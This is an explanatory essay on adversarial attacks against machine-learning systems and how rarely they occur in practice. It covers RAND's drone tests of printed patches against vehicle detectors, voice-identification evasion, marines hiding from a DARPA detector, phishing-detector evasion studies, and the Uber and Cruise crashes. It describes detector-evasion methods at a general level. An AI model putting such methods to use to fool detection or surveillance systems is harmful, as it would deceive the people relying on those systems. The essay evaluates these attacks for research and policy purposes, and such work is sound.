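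In a physical test, a drone photographer filmed a Jeep Wrangler from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through brush and desert, with and without printed patches. The researchers had full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Adding patches to pictures digitally cut detection almost to zero, but the printed patches worked only at low heights. At 100 feet they could make a detector detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but above about that height the pattern was too small for the camera to capture. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from real surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

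The flights are rough evidence. The report gives no detection rates for them, two of the detectors were not designed for desert, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. RAND also calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate would still expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames a second and the patch would fail in one frame in 100. Like the estimates for remembered road signs, this calculation treats each frame as independent, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

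The researchers also tried to disguise voices from software that identifies speakers. It recognised 82% of unaltered Mandarin recordings. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the one that hid sentences in sound files, lowered this to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate, a simple change that people could not hear, lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool transcription software, but an attacker would still have little reason to use the more sophisticated method.

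RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. Its main technical remedy was to combine sensors, because a printed pattern does not affect a radar image. The conclusion is reasonable for patches seen from far above. However, the study did not cover decoys or attackers inside the network, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest a greater risk for any system that accepts digital pictures from strangers, as chatbots do.

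### What attackers do

Paul Scharre describes a much simpler test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from a DARPA project spent days training a detector to recognise marines walking around. They then asked eight marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the detector missed all eight. The marines meant to make the model err, so the box was an adversarial example, and it required no computation or access to the model's weights.

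Criminals don't seem to use the kind of mathematics behind the panda. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), researchers from universities and industry searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not classify 9,000 pages with confidence. The researchers found that most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that security specialists had known for decades. For example, phishers may put a copied logo into capitals and change its font.

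This sample of 9,000 pages contains only those that left the detector uncertain. A skilled attacker would aim for a confident wrong answer, as Biggio and colleagues had recommended in 2013, and a page that achieved this would not have been in the sample. At the end of their presentation, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Facebook's spam filter and a 2021 phishing contest help explain why attackers might not bother with the methods in research papers. Facebook's filter has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale attempts, including attacks that depend on many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond at once, so a spammer gets little feedback. In the contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team needed 320 queries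 but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries, which would have missed the difference in working time.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces one of its cases, in which a commercial phishing detector's logs contained adversarial examples from unknown attackers. The case is so similar to Apruzzese's that both may describe the same pages, so it is safer not to count it as separate evidence.

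Surveys also turn up few attacks. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people who work with AI. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five cases involved training data, and one involved job seekers who flooded a system with applications to find out what worked. The other two involved self-driving cars whose image-recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning, though both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant had seen users test which comments triggered a spam filter and share the results. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and many answers were vague, so the survey cannot show how common attacks are.

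Real attacks are hard to count because a worrying attack can look like harmless behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses to make face recognition more difficult. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, their report on a 2022 expert workshop. They write that attacks had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real ones. The participants expected more attacks wherever fooling a model would bring money or a military advantage.

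Newer evidence has not changed these conclusions much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that watches computer networks for intruders. It cites Apruzzese for this, so it is not an independent check. The sticker tests that UC Irvine announced in 2025 mostly failed on production cars. Jailbreaks, however, spread among ordinary users, who could write them in plain English.

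### Experiments filed as incidents

The AI Incident Database includes the IEEE Spectrum story about the stickered stop sign, although the experiment harmed nobody. It also includes MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), about McAfee's test with tape. Counting the entries without reading them would therefore mix laboratory results and staged tests with accidents.

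Some entries involve no attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* concerns flags with "COOP" written vertically. The OECD's similar collection includes *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), in which the car slowed and stopped but nobody was hurt. Burger King used the error in an advertising campaign. Unlike the stickered stop sign, these objects were not designed to cause errors, and they caused them in cars that people were driving.

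### Two collisions without an attacker

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues studied the official investigation and report that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, which left it too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Whenever it classified her as "other", it assumed that she was standing still.

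Wrong labels contributed to her death, as the famous examples had led people to fear. But the worst fault was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and training the classifier to withstand stickers would not have corrected that. Uber later made the software keep those positions, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. The case also weakens RAND's reassurance about combining sensors, because two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify the woman correctly, and a majority vote would therefore have been wrong.

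In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month. Nobody had altered a sign or anything else the car could see. Testing how the car behaved after a collision might have revealed the fault, but testing it with altered signs would not have.

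The two accidents show that unusual but unplanned situations have caused serious harm, whereas there appears to be no record of harm from altered road signs. However, two accidents are too few to show how often such faults occur compared with attacks.

### What laypeople conclude

Incident records and surveys of specialists do not measure what the public infers from examples like the panda or the turtle. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) studied whether ordinary users would fall for phishing pages that had evaded a real detector, but not what the detector's failure led people to believe about AI.

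A fairly simple experiment could test how the turtle affects people's estimates of real risks. Researchers could show one group the turtle with a typical 2017 headline and another group the same turtle with a sentence about the system it fooled, then ask both how likely an airport scanner is to miss a gun. Comparing their answers with those of a third group that saw no turtle would show whether the picture changed people's estimates.
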